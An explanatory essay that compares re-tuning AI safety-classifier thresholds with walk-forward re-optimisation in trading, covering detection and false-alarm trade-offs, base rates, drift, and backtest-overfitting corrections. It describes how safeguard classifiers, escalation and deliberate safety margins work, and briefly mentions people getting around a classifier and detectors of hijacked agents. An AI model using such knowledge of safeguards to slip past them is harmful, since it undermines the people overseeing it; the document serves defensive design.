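# Walk-forward re-optimisation as a model for re-tuning AI safety thresholds

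## What is a safety threshold, and why would anyone re-tune it?

Companies that offer large language models to the public often run a second, smaller model, called a safety classifier, beside the main one. The classifier reads each request, each response or both, and scores how likely the content is to be harmful. If the score is at or above a set threshold, the system blocks the request, redirects it or escalates it for a closer look; otherwise, the conversation continues. The company usually chooses the threshold using data about past requests, but the requests keep changing afterwards.

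Traders face the same problem because their rules also contain numbers fitted to past data. Many use walk-forward re-optimisation. They choose the parameters on one window of past data, apply them unchanged to the next window, then move both windows forward and repeat. A safety threshold is a single adjustable number with a performance record, so it looks like a natural candidate for the same method.

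### From a score to an action

When the classifier is itself a language model, the score comes from the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues describe a typical method in *Reasoning's Razor* (EACL 2026). They append the opening of an answer to the prompt, take the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word, and rescale them to sum to one. The probability of "Unsafe" is the score, and the default threshold is 0.5. Other classifiers are probes, small statistical models that compute a score from the main model's internal activations with almost no extra computation. OpenAI's moderation service for developers returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag, and the company tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy.

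When a request scores above the threshold, the system may refuse it, escalate it to a human reviewer or a more expensive classifier, or use a fallback, which means sending it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a fallback for Claude Fable 5, whose blocked cybersecurity requests go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

One safeguard can contain several thresholds. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a probe that needs little compute checks every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then takes a weighted average of the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it ultimately flagged 0.05% of queries. The probe's threshold can be low because an unnecessary escalation only uses some extra computing time, and no user notices it.

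### Two error rates, one dial

The false-positive rate is the share of benign requests that the classifier flags. The detection rate, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of harmful requests that it flags; the rest are misses. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a company using a given classifier can reduce misses only by accepting more false positives.

Chegini and colleagues measured how large the downside can be. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to recognise unsafe text, had it write out its reasoning before each verdict, and averaged the results over nine test datasets.

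| False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 15.3% (default threshold of 0.5) | 76.9% |
| 5% | 46.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% |
| 1% | 13.8% |

At its default setting, this classifier flags about one in seven harmless test items. No company could run a popular chatbot that flagged harmless messages this often, though the rate would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, which contains less borderline material than test sets do.

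The threshold has no natural value. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in Southeast Asian languages, found that two fine-tuned classifiers did best at thresholds near 0.1 on a standard measure that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right. On the same measure, the filter in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) did best at 0.60, but the paper warns that another threshold might let through fewer harmful answers at a tolerable rate of refusals. Cunningham and colleagues started instead from an acceptable rate of false alarms. They ran their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and chose the threshold at which 0.1% of the conversations would be refused.

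The choice of test data matters too. The Jev filter gives prompts from AdvBench, a common collection of openly harmful requests, such high scores that almost any threshold stops them. A developer who tested on AdvBench alone would conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because it usually describes a classifier at its default threshold. The Llama model of Chegini and colleagues can give its verdict with or without reasoning first. Reasoning raises its accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. But when the researchers held the false-positive rate at 1%, a setting that a company might actually use, the model detected 13.8% of the harmful material with reasoning and 40.0% without.

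This happens because reasoning pushes the scores towards 0 or 1 even when the model is wrong. Confident mistakes then get mixed with confident correct verdicts, and a stricter threshold cannot separate them. For example, a harmless request for a one-minute video script about making money with AI tools started with a score of 9%, which rose to 99% as the written reasoning turned to scams and get-rich-quick schemes.

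### Rare harm and the base rate

The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful, and for serious harms it is tiny. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, which makes 100 harmful requests and 9,999,900 benign ones. A classifier with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, far better than any in the table above, would catch 95 of the 100 harmful requests. It would also flag about 10,000 benign ones, so less than 1% of its roughly 10,095 flags would be correct.

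With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*, the general formula is:

share of flags that are right = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is this small, false alarms far outnumber correct flags. Even if a classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, under 1% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly 1 in 100,000.

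Axelsson applied this argument to software that detects break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). If 2 log records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion, even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson also thought that most human operators would stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false.

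Base rates differ a good deal between kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thinking. Using the formula with these rates and the same classifier as in the example, about 9% of flags would be correct for psychosis or mania and about 32% for suicidal thinking.

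A general measure of a detector's quality will not reveal any of this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined software meant to detect when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning a randomly chosen attack outscores a randomly chosen harmless run about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of runs, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If they made up 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

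A company also can't estimate the base rate by counting flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates the error when an AI model does the labelling, and for rare violations it comes mostly from false positives. In the example of 10 million requests, counting flags would overstate the amount of harm about a hundredfold.

Whether it is acceptable for 99 flags in 100 to be wrong depends on what happens after a flag. Ten thousand false alarms are one benign request in a thousand. If the only consequence of each is that the user gets a reply from a slightly weaker model, many companies would accept that rate, but it would be a problem for a team of human reviewers who had to check 10,000 cases a day.

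Some developers deliberately block a band of probably benign requests, called the safety margin, so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic says a request has to look very clearly safe to get past Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. The margin also protects against some attacks, since a person who finds a minor way around the classifier may reach only the material inside the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A developer can widen it by lowering the threshold or by training the classifier on a broader definition of harm. Either way, some of the false positives are intentional, and a tuning routine that treated every one as an error would gradually remove the margin.

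### Why a good threshold goes stale

A threshold's false-positive rate and detection rate depend on the requests it is applied to. Distribution shift is a change over time in the requests, in the share that is harmful, or in what a given score means.

Sometimes the requests change, while the right verdict on any given request stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime pictures and then has to work at night. Similarly, a chatbot that became popular with toxicology students would get many more harmless questions about poisons. Such a shift can greatly raise the rate of false alarms. At one fixed threshold, the hijacking study's detector flagged 11.8% of the ordinary benign runs and 38.7% of the harder harmless cases. Milder differences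 appear between test data and real use. Two of the Anthropic systems, both with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic.

The harmful share of requests can also change while harmful and benign requests each look the same as before, which is called label shift or prior probability shift. Doctors see this every winter, when flu has the same symptoms as in summer but a larger share of coughing patients have it. Under label shift, the classifier's false-positive and detection rates stay the same, but the number of errors changes. If the base rate in the worked example rose tenfold, the classifier would miss 50 harmful requests a day instead of 5.

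Such a rise can be hard to see. *DriftGuard* (2026) tracked online comments over time and found that the share attacking people's identity rose by about three percentage points, while a general measure of change in the comments stayed below its alarm level. The model's estimated risk of missing toxic comments also went up, so the rise in attacks was probably not the only change. The block rate can't replace such monitoring. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that harm a classifier misses counts as passed traffic and leaves the number of blocks unchanged.

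A threshold may also need re-tuning when a developer replaces the classifier behind it, because the same score can then mean something different. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced a classifier whose scores are calibrated to match the actual likelihood of harm, so about 60% of items that score 0.60 should be harmful. A customer who kept an old threshold after switching to the new model may have unknowingly applied a different standard. OpenAI now warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that policies based on its scores may need recalibration.

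A score's meaning can change without a new model if people revise their view of what counts as harmful. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls this concept shift and associates it with fields where the classes depend on a frame of reference, as "harmful" surely does. In practice these changes happen together. When the harmful share rises, for instance, a previously calibrated score of 0.60 understates the risk until somebody recalibrates it.

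### What a new threshold can repair

A company whose safeguard has drifted can respond without changing the threshold. It can retrain the classifier on newer examples, which changes the scores and so the range of available trade-offs. It can also rewrite the policy, the written description of what the classifier should catch, and retrain the classifier to match. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports a rewrite of this kind, after which biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing.

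Moving the threshold changes neither the model nor the policy. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), which tests a detector of unsafe requests that combine text and images, recommends the threshold because it lets a developer adapt the balance between safety and usefulness to a new deployment without retraining anything. The change takes effect at once and is easy to undo, but it does not affect the order in which the classifier ranks requests. If a student's virology homework scores higher than a well-disguised question about weapons, any threshold that blocks the weapons question also blocks the homework.

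Sandoval and Topcu provide some evidence on how often a light adjustment is enough, though they didn't study thresholds specifically. They added a small corrective layer to an unmodified classifier. The layer uses the classifier's internal state to estimate whether each verdict conflicts with the company's policy, and reverses the verdicts that probably do. The researchers then simulated 100 episodes of drift by adding kinds of harm that were not used in the layer's initial training. Using a limited number of labelled examples, refitting the layer kept performance close to its earlier standard in 79 episodes and left the other 21 for retraining. That is encouraging for light adjustments, but the layer has thousands of adjustable parameters while a threshold has one, and the drift came from a dataset rather than live users.

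The threshold is the part of a safeguard that a company could feasibly adjust every month, or even every week, if it had a rule for doing so. Could it use a routine from trading research to decide when to move the threshold, and how far?

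## How does walk-forward re-optimisation work in trading research?

Suppose a trading rule buys a share whenever its price rises above its average over the last *N* days. To choose *N*, a trader can try many values on past prices and keep the most profitable one. But a trader who tries enough values will probably find one that did well by luck. This is called overfitting. The chosen value fits chance patterns in the past prices, so the rule does well on those prices but may lose money in live trading.

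Robert Pardo, a trader and software developer, set out a remedy in *Design, Testing, and Optimization of Trading Systems* (1992) and expanded it in a second edition, retitled *The Evaluation and Optimization of Trading Strategies* (2008). Under his method, a trader judges a rule only by its results on data not used to choose its parameters, and repeats the process across many years of history.

### The procedure

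1. **Fix the rule and the parameter grid.** Write down the rule and list every value that each parameter may take.
2. **Choose an objective.** This is the single figure that ranks the candidates. It could be profit, or the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns.
3. **Optimise in-sample.** Calculate the objective for every candidate on the in-sample window and pick the winner.
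4. **Freeze the winner.** Make no further changes to the parameters, whatever happens next.
5. **Trade the next window.** Apply the frozen parameters to the out-of-sample window and record the result, good or bad.
6. **Roll on.** Move both windows forward and return to step 3, until the data run out.
7. **Join the out-of-sample results.** Lay them end to end and judge the strategy on the joined record.

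Pardo's main example is a rule for trading futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The rule had three parameters, with 625 possible combinations of values. He found the best combination for the 36 months from January 1990 to December 1992, traded it from January to June 1993, then moved both periods forward six months and repeated the process. After 30 rounds, he joined the six-month trading periods into a 15-year record in which the parameters were always chosen from earlier data.

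The choice of objective affects which parameter value the search selects. In another of Pardo's examples, the only parameter is the length of a moving average. A 6-day average made $12,500, but a 5-day average lost $500 and a 7-day average made only $3,000. A 13-day average made $7,000, and its neighbours made $6,500 and $5,000. The search selects the 6-day average if the objective is profit alone, but the 13-day average if the objective is the mean profit of a value and its two neighbours, which is $6,167 for the 13-day average and $5,000 for the 6-day. Pardo prefers the 13-day average because an isolated peak is usually a statistical accident.

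Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework*, turn this preference into a rule. They keep only the settings whose Sharpe ratio is at least 90% of the best found, then discard any setting where moving one step on the grid sharply reduces performance or causes a much larger loss.

Walk-forward re-optimisation is also a routine for live trading. A trader whose historical test used six-month trading windows should re-optimise every six months, and Pardo insists on keeping to the schedule whether or not the trader thinks the rule needs it. The historical test simulates this routine on past data, so the joined record measures how well a policy such as "tune on three years, then trade for six months" would have worked. It doesn't show that any particular parameter value works, because the parameters may change at every round.

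### Windows, steps and gaps

The in-sample window can move in two ways. A rolling window stays the same length, dropping its oldest data as it advances. An anchored window keeps its starting date and grows. TradeStation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, part of the documentation for a commercial program based on Pardo's book, gives an example that starts with four years of data. With a rolling window, the trader optimises on years 1 to 4 and trades year 5, then optimises on years 2 to 5 and trades year 6. With an anchored window, the second optimisation uses years 1 to 5 and the third uses years 1 to 6.

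A rolling window reacts faster than an anchored one because recent data makes up more of it. In Pardo's 36-month window, the newest six months were always a sixth of the data. If he had anchored the window in January 1990, they would have made up only about 3% by mid-2007. But the anchored window would still have included data from the early 1990s, which might have helped if similar conditions returned.

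Kashif and Ślepaczuk (2024), in *LSTM-ARIMA as a Hybrid Approach in Algorithmic Investment Strategies*, tuned forecasting models for three stock indices on 1,250 trading days, about five years, and traded the next 250. They chose rolling windows because they considered them more robust.

Pardo suggests starting with an out-of-sample window 25 to 35% as long as the in-sample one, although the right lengths depend on how fast the market changes. A short in-sample window contains less evidence, but Pardo argues that each optimisation can still use a fairly short, recent stretch of data because the statistical weight comes from the length of the joined record. This only works if the record contains enough rounds and trades. TradeStation recommends at least 10 rounds, with at least 30 trades in each out-of-sample window.

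The step size is the distance that both windows move between rounds. Traders usually make it equal to the length of the out-of-sample window, so that each day appears in the joined record exactly once. A smaller step makes the out-of-sample windows overlap, so that some days count more than once, while a larger step skips some days.

Information can also leak between adjacent windows. Suppose the search scores each trade by its profit ten days later. The score for a trade opened on the last day of the in-sample window then depends on out-of-sample prices, so the search has already used some of the data meant to test it. A rule that uses a 20-day average also relies partly on in-sample prices during its first few weeks out-of-sample, and a position left open at the boundary carries its gains or losses into the next window.

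Nguyen and colleagues therefore leave a gap. In their first round, they optimised on January to March 2024, skipped the first five days of April and tested from 6 April to the end of June. They also started each test with no open positions. The gap was the same length in every round, which stopped anyone from adjusting it to improve the results. It has a small drawback, since the skipped days drop out of the joined record and the parameters are slightly older when the trader first uses them.

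### Walk-forward efficiency

Parameters nearly always look better on the data that selected them than on later data. Pardo measures the difference with walk-forward efficiency:

walk-forward efficiency = annualised out-of-sample profit / annualised in-sample profit

Both profits are annual rates because the two windows differ in length. If a strategy has an efficiency of 75% and its latest optimisation shows a profit of $20,000 a year, Pardo would expect about $15,000 a year in live trading.

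The customary pass mark for walk-forward efficiency is 50%. Pardo writes that robust strategies have efficiencies above 50 or 60%, and that a figure of 25% probably means something is wrong. He attributes the higher figure to research but names no study there. TradeStation's *Walk-Forward Summary (Out-Of-Sample)* calls 50% a rule of thumb. That description is right, because no theorem shows that 50% separates strategies that will make money from those that won't.

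The ratio depends on the market as well as the tuning. Pardo acknowledges that a strategy can score above 100% because the later months happened to suit it better.

Pardo's 30-round example shows that the result can depend heavily on how a trader calculates efficiency. He pooled the profits from all the rounds and got an efficiency of 135%, which passes easily. But his table also gives an efficiency for each round, and these average 19.9%, which fails badly.

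The difference comes from two very good half-years. The strategy made $168,113 in total, and about 95% of that came from the first half of 1999 ($78,450) and the first half of 2000 ($81,000). The other 28 windows, which cover 14 years of trading, made $8,663 between them, and 12 of them lost money. Pardo nevertheless concludes that the strategy is robust and ready to trade, which seems generous given that it roughly broke even in those 14 years.

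Under TradeStation's check for this problem, a result may be invalid if one unusually good period supplies more than half of the net profit. Pardo's best window supplied 48%, so his result would narrowly pass if the trader checked each window separately. But the 18 months from January 1999 to June 2000 supplied 97%.

The ratio can become meaningless when either figure is negative. In one of the rounds that Nguyen and colleagues ran, the Sharpe ratio was −4.81 in-sample and 3.81 out-of-sample. That gives an efficiency of about −0.8, which would fail any pass mark even though the out-of-sample result was excellent. They suggest that differences between the two simulations may explain the strange in-sample figure, and recommend an audit. The ratio can also make a losing rule look acceptable, which is a worse mistake. A rule that loses $2,000 a year in-sample and $1,000 a year out-of-sample has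 an efficiency of 0.5.

Nguyen and colleagues report the ratio only as a diagnostic. To pass their test, a strategy has to meet minimum standards, including a Sharpe ratio of 2, in at least two of three out-of-sample windows. A strategy fails if it has a catastrophic loss in any window.

### An example with thresholds: PepsiCo and Coca-Cola

In *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure*, Graziano (2026) used walk-forward re-optimisation to tune the thresholds of a strategy for trading PepsiCo and Coca-Cola shares. The strategy is a form of pairs trading, which is a bet that two related share prices will come back together after drifting apart.

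Graziano first estimated the usual link between the two prices from data for 2013 to 2018:

log(PepsiCo price) = 1.662 × log(Coca-Cola price) − 1.409 + spread

When Coca-Cola's price was 1% higher, PepsiCo's was typically about 1.66% higher. The spread is the part of PepsiCo's price that this relationship doesn't explain. In those years, the spread tended to return to its normal level, and about half of a typical deviation disappeared within 32 trading days.

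The strategy calculates a score by dividing the spread's distance from normal by the spread's standard deviation. When the score moves beyond an entry threshold in either direction, the strategy buys the share that looks cheap and sells the one that looks expensive. It closes the position when the score returns to within a smaller exit threshold. For example, with an entry threshold of 2 and an exit threshold of 0.5, it opens a position when the spread is two standard deviations from normal and closes it at half a standard deviation. A lower entry threshold produces more trades, but each one has a smaller potential profit and still incurs trading costs.

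In the walk-forward test, Graziano re-optimised only the two thresholds and kept the estimated link fixed, much as a company might re-tune a safety threshold without retraining the classifier. In each of three rounds, he chose the thresholds that maximised the Sharpe ratio after trading costs over two years of data, then tested them on the following year. The account started with $100,000.

| In-sample window | Out-of-sample window | Entry threshold | Exit threshold | Out-of-sample Sharpe ratio | Profit or loss | Trades |
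|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 2020 | 1.30 | 0.65 | 2.14 | $13,794 | 12 |
| 2019–2020 | 2021 | 2.15 | 0.35 | −0.07 | −$391 | 1 |
| 2020–2021 | 2022 | 2.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −$2,796 | 1 |

The joined record has a Sharpe ratio of 0.64, which looks respectable and is close to the 0.67 that Graziano obtained by choosing the best thresholds for all of 2018–2023 in hindsight. Someone who saw only these two figures might conclude that the tuning worked almost as well on new data as on old.

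The yearly results look very different. The joined ratio treats three years of daily returns as one series, so a very good year can outweigh two slightly bad ones. Of the 14 trades, 12 came in 2020, and that year's profit was larger than the total for all three years. A trader who had started using the method in January 2021 would have lost money in both 2021 and 2022.

Even so, the two losing years are weak evidence that the thresholds were bad. Each contains a single trade, and a Sharpe ratio based on one trade is little help in predicting the next trade's result. The test has three rounds and 14 trades, whereas TradeStation recommends at least 10 rounds and 300 trades. The test therefore supports the strategy in one unusual year and provides almost no information about the other two.

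The COVID-19 pandemic made 2020 unusual. Between February and April, volatility rose very quickly and the spread then swung back sharply, which is the kind of movement the strategy exploits. To measure the effect, Graziano removed those months from the 2018–2023 data and optimised again. The best thresholds were still 2.15 for entry and 0.50 for exit, and the number of trades fell only from 9 to 8. But the profit dropped from $16,941 to $5,759 and the Sharpe ratio from 0.67 to 0.28, which was too low to rule out luck after correcting for the 901 pairs of thresholds tested.

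Walk-forward re-optimisation assumes that the next window will resemble the last one, yet the strategy did best in 2020, when the pandemic broke that assumption. The thresholds for 2020 came from 2018 and 2019 data and happened to suit the shock. Both later in-sample windows included the shock, and both times the search chose a much higher entry threshold. The spread then rarely moved far enough to trigger a trade. The search may have fitted the thresholds to a crisis that had already passed, although with so few trades this is only a plausible reading.

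Graziano also ran a final test on data from 2023 onwards, using the thresholds of 2.15 and 0.50 from the 2018–2023 optimisation. At the strategy's earlier pace, this period should have produced 5 to 10 trades, but it produced only one. The strategy opened a position early on, and the spread never came back far enough to reach the exit threshold, so Graziano closed it artificially at the end of the data, at a loss of $28,131.

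The link between the shares seems to have broken down. When Graziano estimated it again on the new data, the coefficient had fallen from 1.662 to −0.238, meaning that the two prices now tended to move slightly in opposite directions instead of rising together. A statistical test no longer found good evidence of any stable long-run link, so a trader could not rely on the new coefficient either. Graziano is cautious about the cause, because the test has limited power on a sample of this length and one trade is not enough to establish it.

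In this last test, Graziano kept both the thresholds and the original link fixed for the whole period, so the loss of $28,131 is not a failure of walk-forward re-optimisation. A trader who followed Pardo's routine would have chosen new thresholds at least once, and nobody knows how those would have performed.

Graziano also tried updating the link while keeping the thresholds fixed. One version re-estimated the link each day from the previous 504 trading days, about two years, and lost $27,163 on a single trade. Another used a Kalman filter, which revises an estimate slightly with each new observation. That version made five trades and lost $32,752, more than the version that never adapted.

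Re-tuning the thresholds might have limited the damage. A higher entry threshold could have kept the strategy out of the market, and a looser exit threshold could have closed the losing position sooner if the spread had moved partway back. But the strategy profits when the spread returns to normal, and if the spread has stopped doing that, changing the thresholds can at best make the strategy trade less.

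## What does a good walk-forward result show, and what does it leave untested?

A walk-forward test scores a routine for choosing parameters, so a good result is a reason to keep using the routine. Pan, Ding and Giesecke (2026), in *Agentic Empirical Asset Pricing*, apply the same idea to a system of AI agents that invents formulas for predicting share returns. Backtesting one batch of formulas (simulating their use on past data) can't distinguish a system that is good at finding formulas from one that got lucky once, so Pan et al. reran the whole search once a year through the test period, using only the data available at each date. The version that kept searching had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.96 over three runs, while a version that kept its first batch had 0.71. These figures ignore trading costs, which could be higher for a system that keeps changing its formulas. Still, the gap is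 evidence for repeating the search, rather than for any particular formulas it found.

### The error that the method prevents

Walk-forward testing prevents a trader from scoring a choice on the data used to make it. Sun and Lyuu (2022), in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, show how misleading such a score can be. They simulated 800 days of prices as a random walk, in which each day's change is a new random draw. No trading rule has an expected profit on such prices, because past changes don't help predict the next one.

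They then searched for the best version of a simple rule that opens a position on a fixed day of each month, holds it for a set number of days and exits early if the loss grows too large. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.62 on the first 400 days and about −1.02 on the next 400. The search had fitted noise. For example, if prices happen to rise between the 12th and the 17th of most months, it will find a rule that buys on the 12th and holds for five days. The later loss was also luck, since the rule's expected profit on new data is zero.

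An out-of-sample window exposes this kind of mistake. López de Prado (2017), in *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail*, criticises walk-forward testing but grants that the result describes something a trader could have done, and that the search never uses the test data as long as nothing leaks across the boundary between windows.

Walk-forward testing exposes overfitting but doesn't stop it, because each round still picks the settings that did best in-sample. Sheppert (2026), in *The GT-Score*, tuned three common trading rules on shares in 50 large American companies, using four years of data at a time and testing on the next two. Tuning for profit, the Sharpe ratio or a similar ratio gave an out-of-sample return that was only 18 or 19% of the in-sample return. Tuning for the GT-Score, a new objective that also rewards steady returns and a clear lead over simply holding the shares,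 raised the figure to 36.5%.

The ratio doubled because the GT-Score chose parameters with in-sample returns half as high. The average out-of-sample return was slightly lower with the GT-Score, at 18.5%, than with plain profit, at 19.0%. Adjusting for the lengths of the windows gives a walk-forward efficiency of roughly 73% for the GT-Score and 38% for plain profit. Plain profit would therefore fail the customary pass mark of 50%, even though it earned slightly more out of sample.

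### Choosing the best of many walk-forward results

The researcher with the random walk might see the −1.02 and try again with a longer in-sample window, another objective or another rule. Each test scores parameters only on later data. But if the researcher reports the best result, the window, objective and rule behind it were chosen using the same data that scored them. Five in-sample lengths, four out-of-sample lengths and three objectives already give 60 joined records for a single rule.

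López de Prado warns that repeated testing on the same data will probably produce a false discovery, even if each test is walk-forward. He says it typically takes about 20 attempts to find one at the usual 5% significance level. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in 20 is 64%.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for how good the best of these worthless strategies will look. Take *N* independent strategies whose true Sharpe ratios are all zero, and suppose that the estimates have normally distributed errors. Measured in standard errors, the expected value of the highest estimate is:

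expected maximum ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(*eN*))

Here γ is about 0.577, *e* is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. Graziano tested 901 pairs of thresholds for PepsiCo and Coca-Cola, so the formula gives 0.423 × 3.06 + 0.577 × 3.35, or about 3.2 standard errors.

The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, if the true ratio is zero. With five years of data, the luckiest of the worthless strategies would look like this:

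| Independent strategies tried | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Expected best annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.7 |
| 45 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 901 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Bailey and colleagues advise anyone with five years of data to try no more than 45 independent configurations, because beyond that luck alone should produce a Sharpe ratio of 1. Someone who tried 901 would need about ten years of data to meet the same standard.

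These figures overstate the problem when the trials resemble one another. Neighbouring thresholds make nearly the same trades, so 901 pairs amount to far fewer than 901 independent trials. But López de Prado argues that walk-forward results are especially noisy because many of the decisions rest on a small part of the data. Noise spreads out the results of worthless strategies, which makes the best one look better.

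As a precaution, researchers can hold back a final stretch of data until the search is over. Nguyen and colleagues use theirs only after a strategy has passed the walk-forward stage. A single test on untouched data is fair no matter how many candidates were tried before it, but if the strategy fails and the researcher changes the rule, a second test on the same data is no longer fair. Outsiders can rarely check whether a researcher has retested in this way.

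Even untouched data may not be new to the researcher. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) point out that experienced researchers may unintentionally use what they know about how markets behaved during the test period. For example, anyone designing a rule today knows that share prices crashed in March 2020. AI systems can also have knowledge of the test period. Pan and colleagues used the same recent language model, GPT-5.2, at every historical date, and acknowledge that its general knowledge of which kinds of formula had worked could have influenced its proposals.

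The safest test data are data that don't exist yet. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish how it performed over the next six months.

### Correcting for the search

If the search has already happened, a researcher can raise the standard that the winner must meet. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced, does this in two steps. The first calculates SR\*, the Sharpe ratio that the best of *N* worthless strategies should reach by luck:

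SR\* = standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios × expected maximum for *N* trials

The second compares the winner's Sharpe ratio, SR, with this hurdle:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Z[(SR − SR\*) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + ¼ × (kurtosis − 1) × SR²)]

*T* is the number of returns, and Z converts the result into a probability. Both Sharpe ratios must use the same time unit as the returns, so daily returns require daily ratios. Skewness measures how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are. A strategy that usually makes small gains but occasionally suffers a huge loss gets a lower score than its Sharpe ratio alone would suggest.

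Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of normally distributed daily returns. If it was the only strategy tried, the hurdle is zero and the formula gives more than 99.9%. If it was the best of 45 independent strategies whose annual Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.45, the figure falls to about 87%. If it was the best of 901 such strategies, the figure is about 55%.

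The result comes from a significance test and ignores how plausible the strategy was to begin with, although López de Prado describes it as the probability that the true Sharpe ratio exceeds the hurdle. It also depends on an accurate *N* that includes the trials the researcher abandoned after a quick look, and published backtests almost never give one. Harvey (2013) proposes a related correction, a "haircut" that reduces the reported Sharpe ratio to allow for multiple tests. Sun and Lyuu note that this haircut is generally small for very high ratios and large for modest ones, which are more likely to be flukes.

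The probability of backtest overfitting evaluates the search for the best configuration. In the paper of that name, Bailey and colleagues define it as the probability that the configuration with the best in-sample result ranks below the median of all configurations out-of-sample. To estimate it, a researcher records the returns of every configuration and cuts the record into an even number of equal blocks. Half the blocks serve as in-sample data and the rest as out-of-sample data. The researcher finds the in-sample winner, notes its out-of-sample rank, and repeats this for every possible way of dividing the blocks into halves. The estimate is the share of divisions in which the winner ranks in the bottom half out-of-sample. fynance's *pbo* implements this procedure with 16 blocks by default, which gives 12,870 divisions.

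An estimate near 50% suggests that the search does no better than picking a configuration at random. The measure uses only ranks, so it can't show whether the winner makes money. A search that reliably finds the least bad of 100 losing rules still gets an excellent score. If all the configurations perform almost equally well, a score of 50% may be harmless.

A large number of divisions can also make the result look more precise than it is, because dividing five years of prices in more ways adds no new data. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) objects that the out-of-sample sets are highly correlated, since they reuse the same blocks in different combinations.

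### The limits of a single history

A researcher who runs only one walk-forward test doesn't need to correct for having tried many, but still has only one history to test on. López de Prado argues that the order of events in that history can determine the result. He imagines a strategy that starts learning from the S&P 500 in January 2007. Until March 2009, the market both rises and falls, so the strategy learns to stay neutral. A long rally then dominates the data, and by 2017 the strategy mostly predicts further rises. If the same events had happened in reverse order, the strategy would have learned to buy during the rally and then gone through the crash.

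He also disputes the usual defence of walk-forward testing, that using later data to predict earlier data gives results that are too good. He says that if this were true, tests run backwards through time would systematically beat tests run forwards, and they don't. He gives no figures for this in the article, so it is hard to know how general the finding is.

His alternative is combinatorial purged cross-validation. Suppose a researcher divides the data into six consecutive groups and holds out two at a time for testing:

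1. There are 15 ways to choose the two test groups. For each one, the researcher tunes the strategy on the other four groups and tests it on the chosen pair.
2. Before tuning, the researcher removes any observation whose outcome overlaps in time with the test data. López de Prado calls this purging. An embargo also removes observations that come just after a test group, because conditions tend to persist from one day to the next.
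3. Each group appears in five of the 15 tests. The researcher can therefore assemble five complete records, each covering all six groups once.

With more groups, the method can produce thousands of records. The researcher gets a range of Sharpe ratios instead of the single ratio from walk-forward testing, and can see how much the result depends on which data the tuning used. But all the records come from the same history. If that history doesn't include a banking crisis, recombining it won't show how the strategy would perform in one.

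The main reply is that only walk-forward testing follows the order in which people make decisions. When the second group is a test group, combinatorial cross-validation may tune the strategy on groups three to six, which no trader could have seen at that point. The resulting record is therefore weak evidence of how well a schedule such as "re-tune every six months" would have kept up with a changing market. This seems a decisive reason to use walk-forward testing to judge a re-tuning schedule. López de Prado's method is better suited to checking whether a strategy's success depends on one lucky arrangement of the data.

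The comparative evidence fits this division of labour. Deep, Deep and Lamptey (2025) report in *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* that a 2024 comparison of the methods by Arian and colleagues found combinatorial purged cross-validation better at reducing the risk of overfitting. Deep and colleagues add that walk-forward testing remains the industry standard for realistic simulation.

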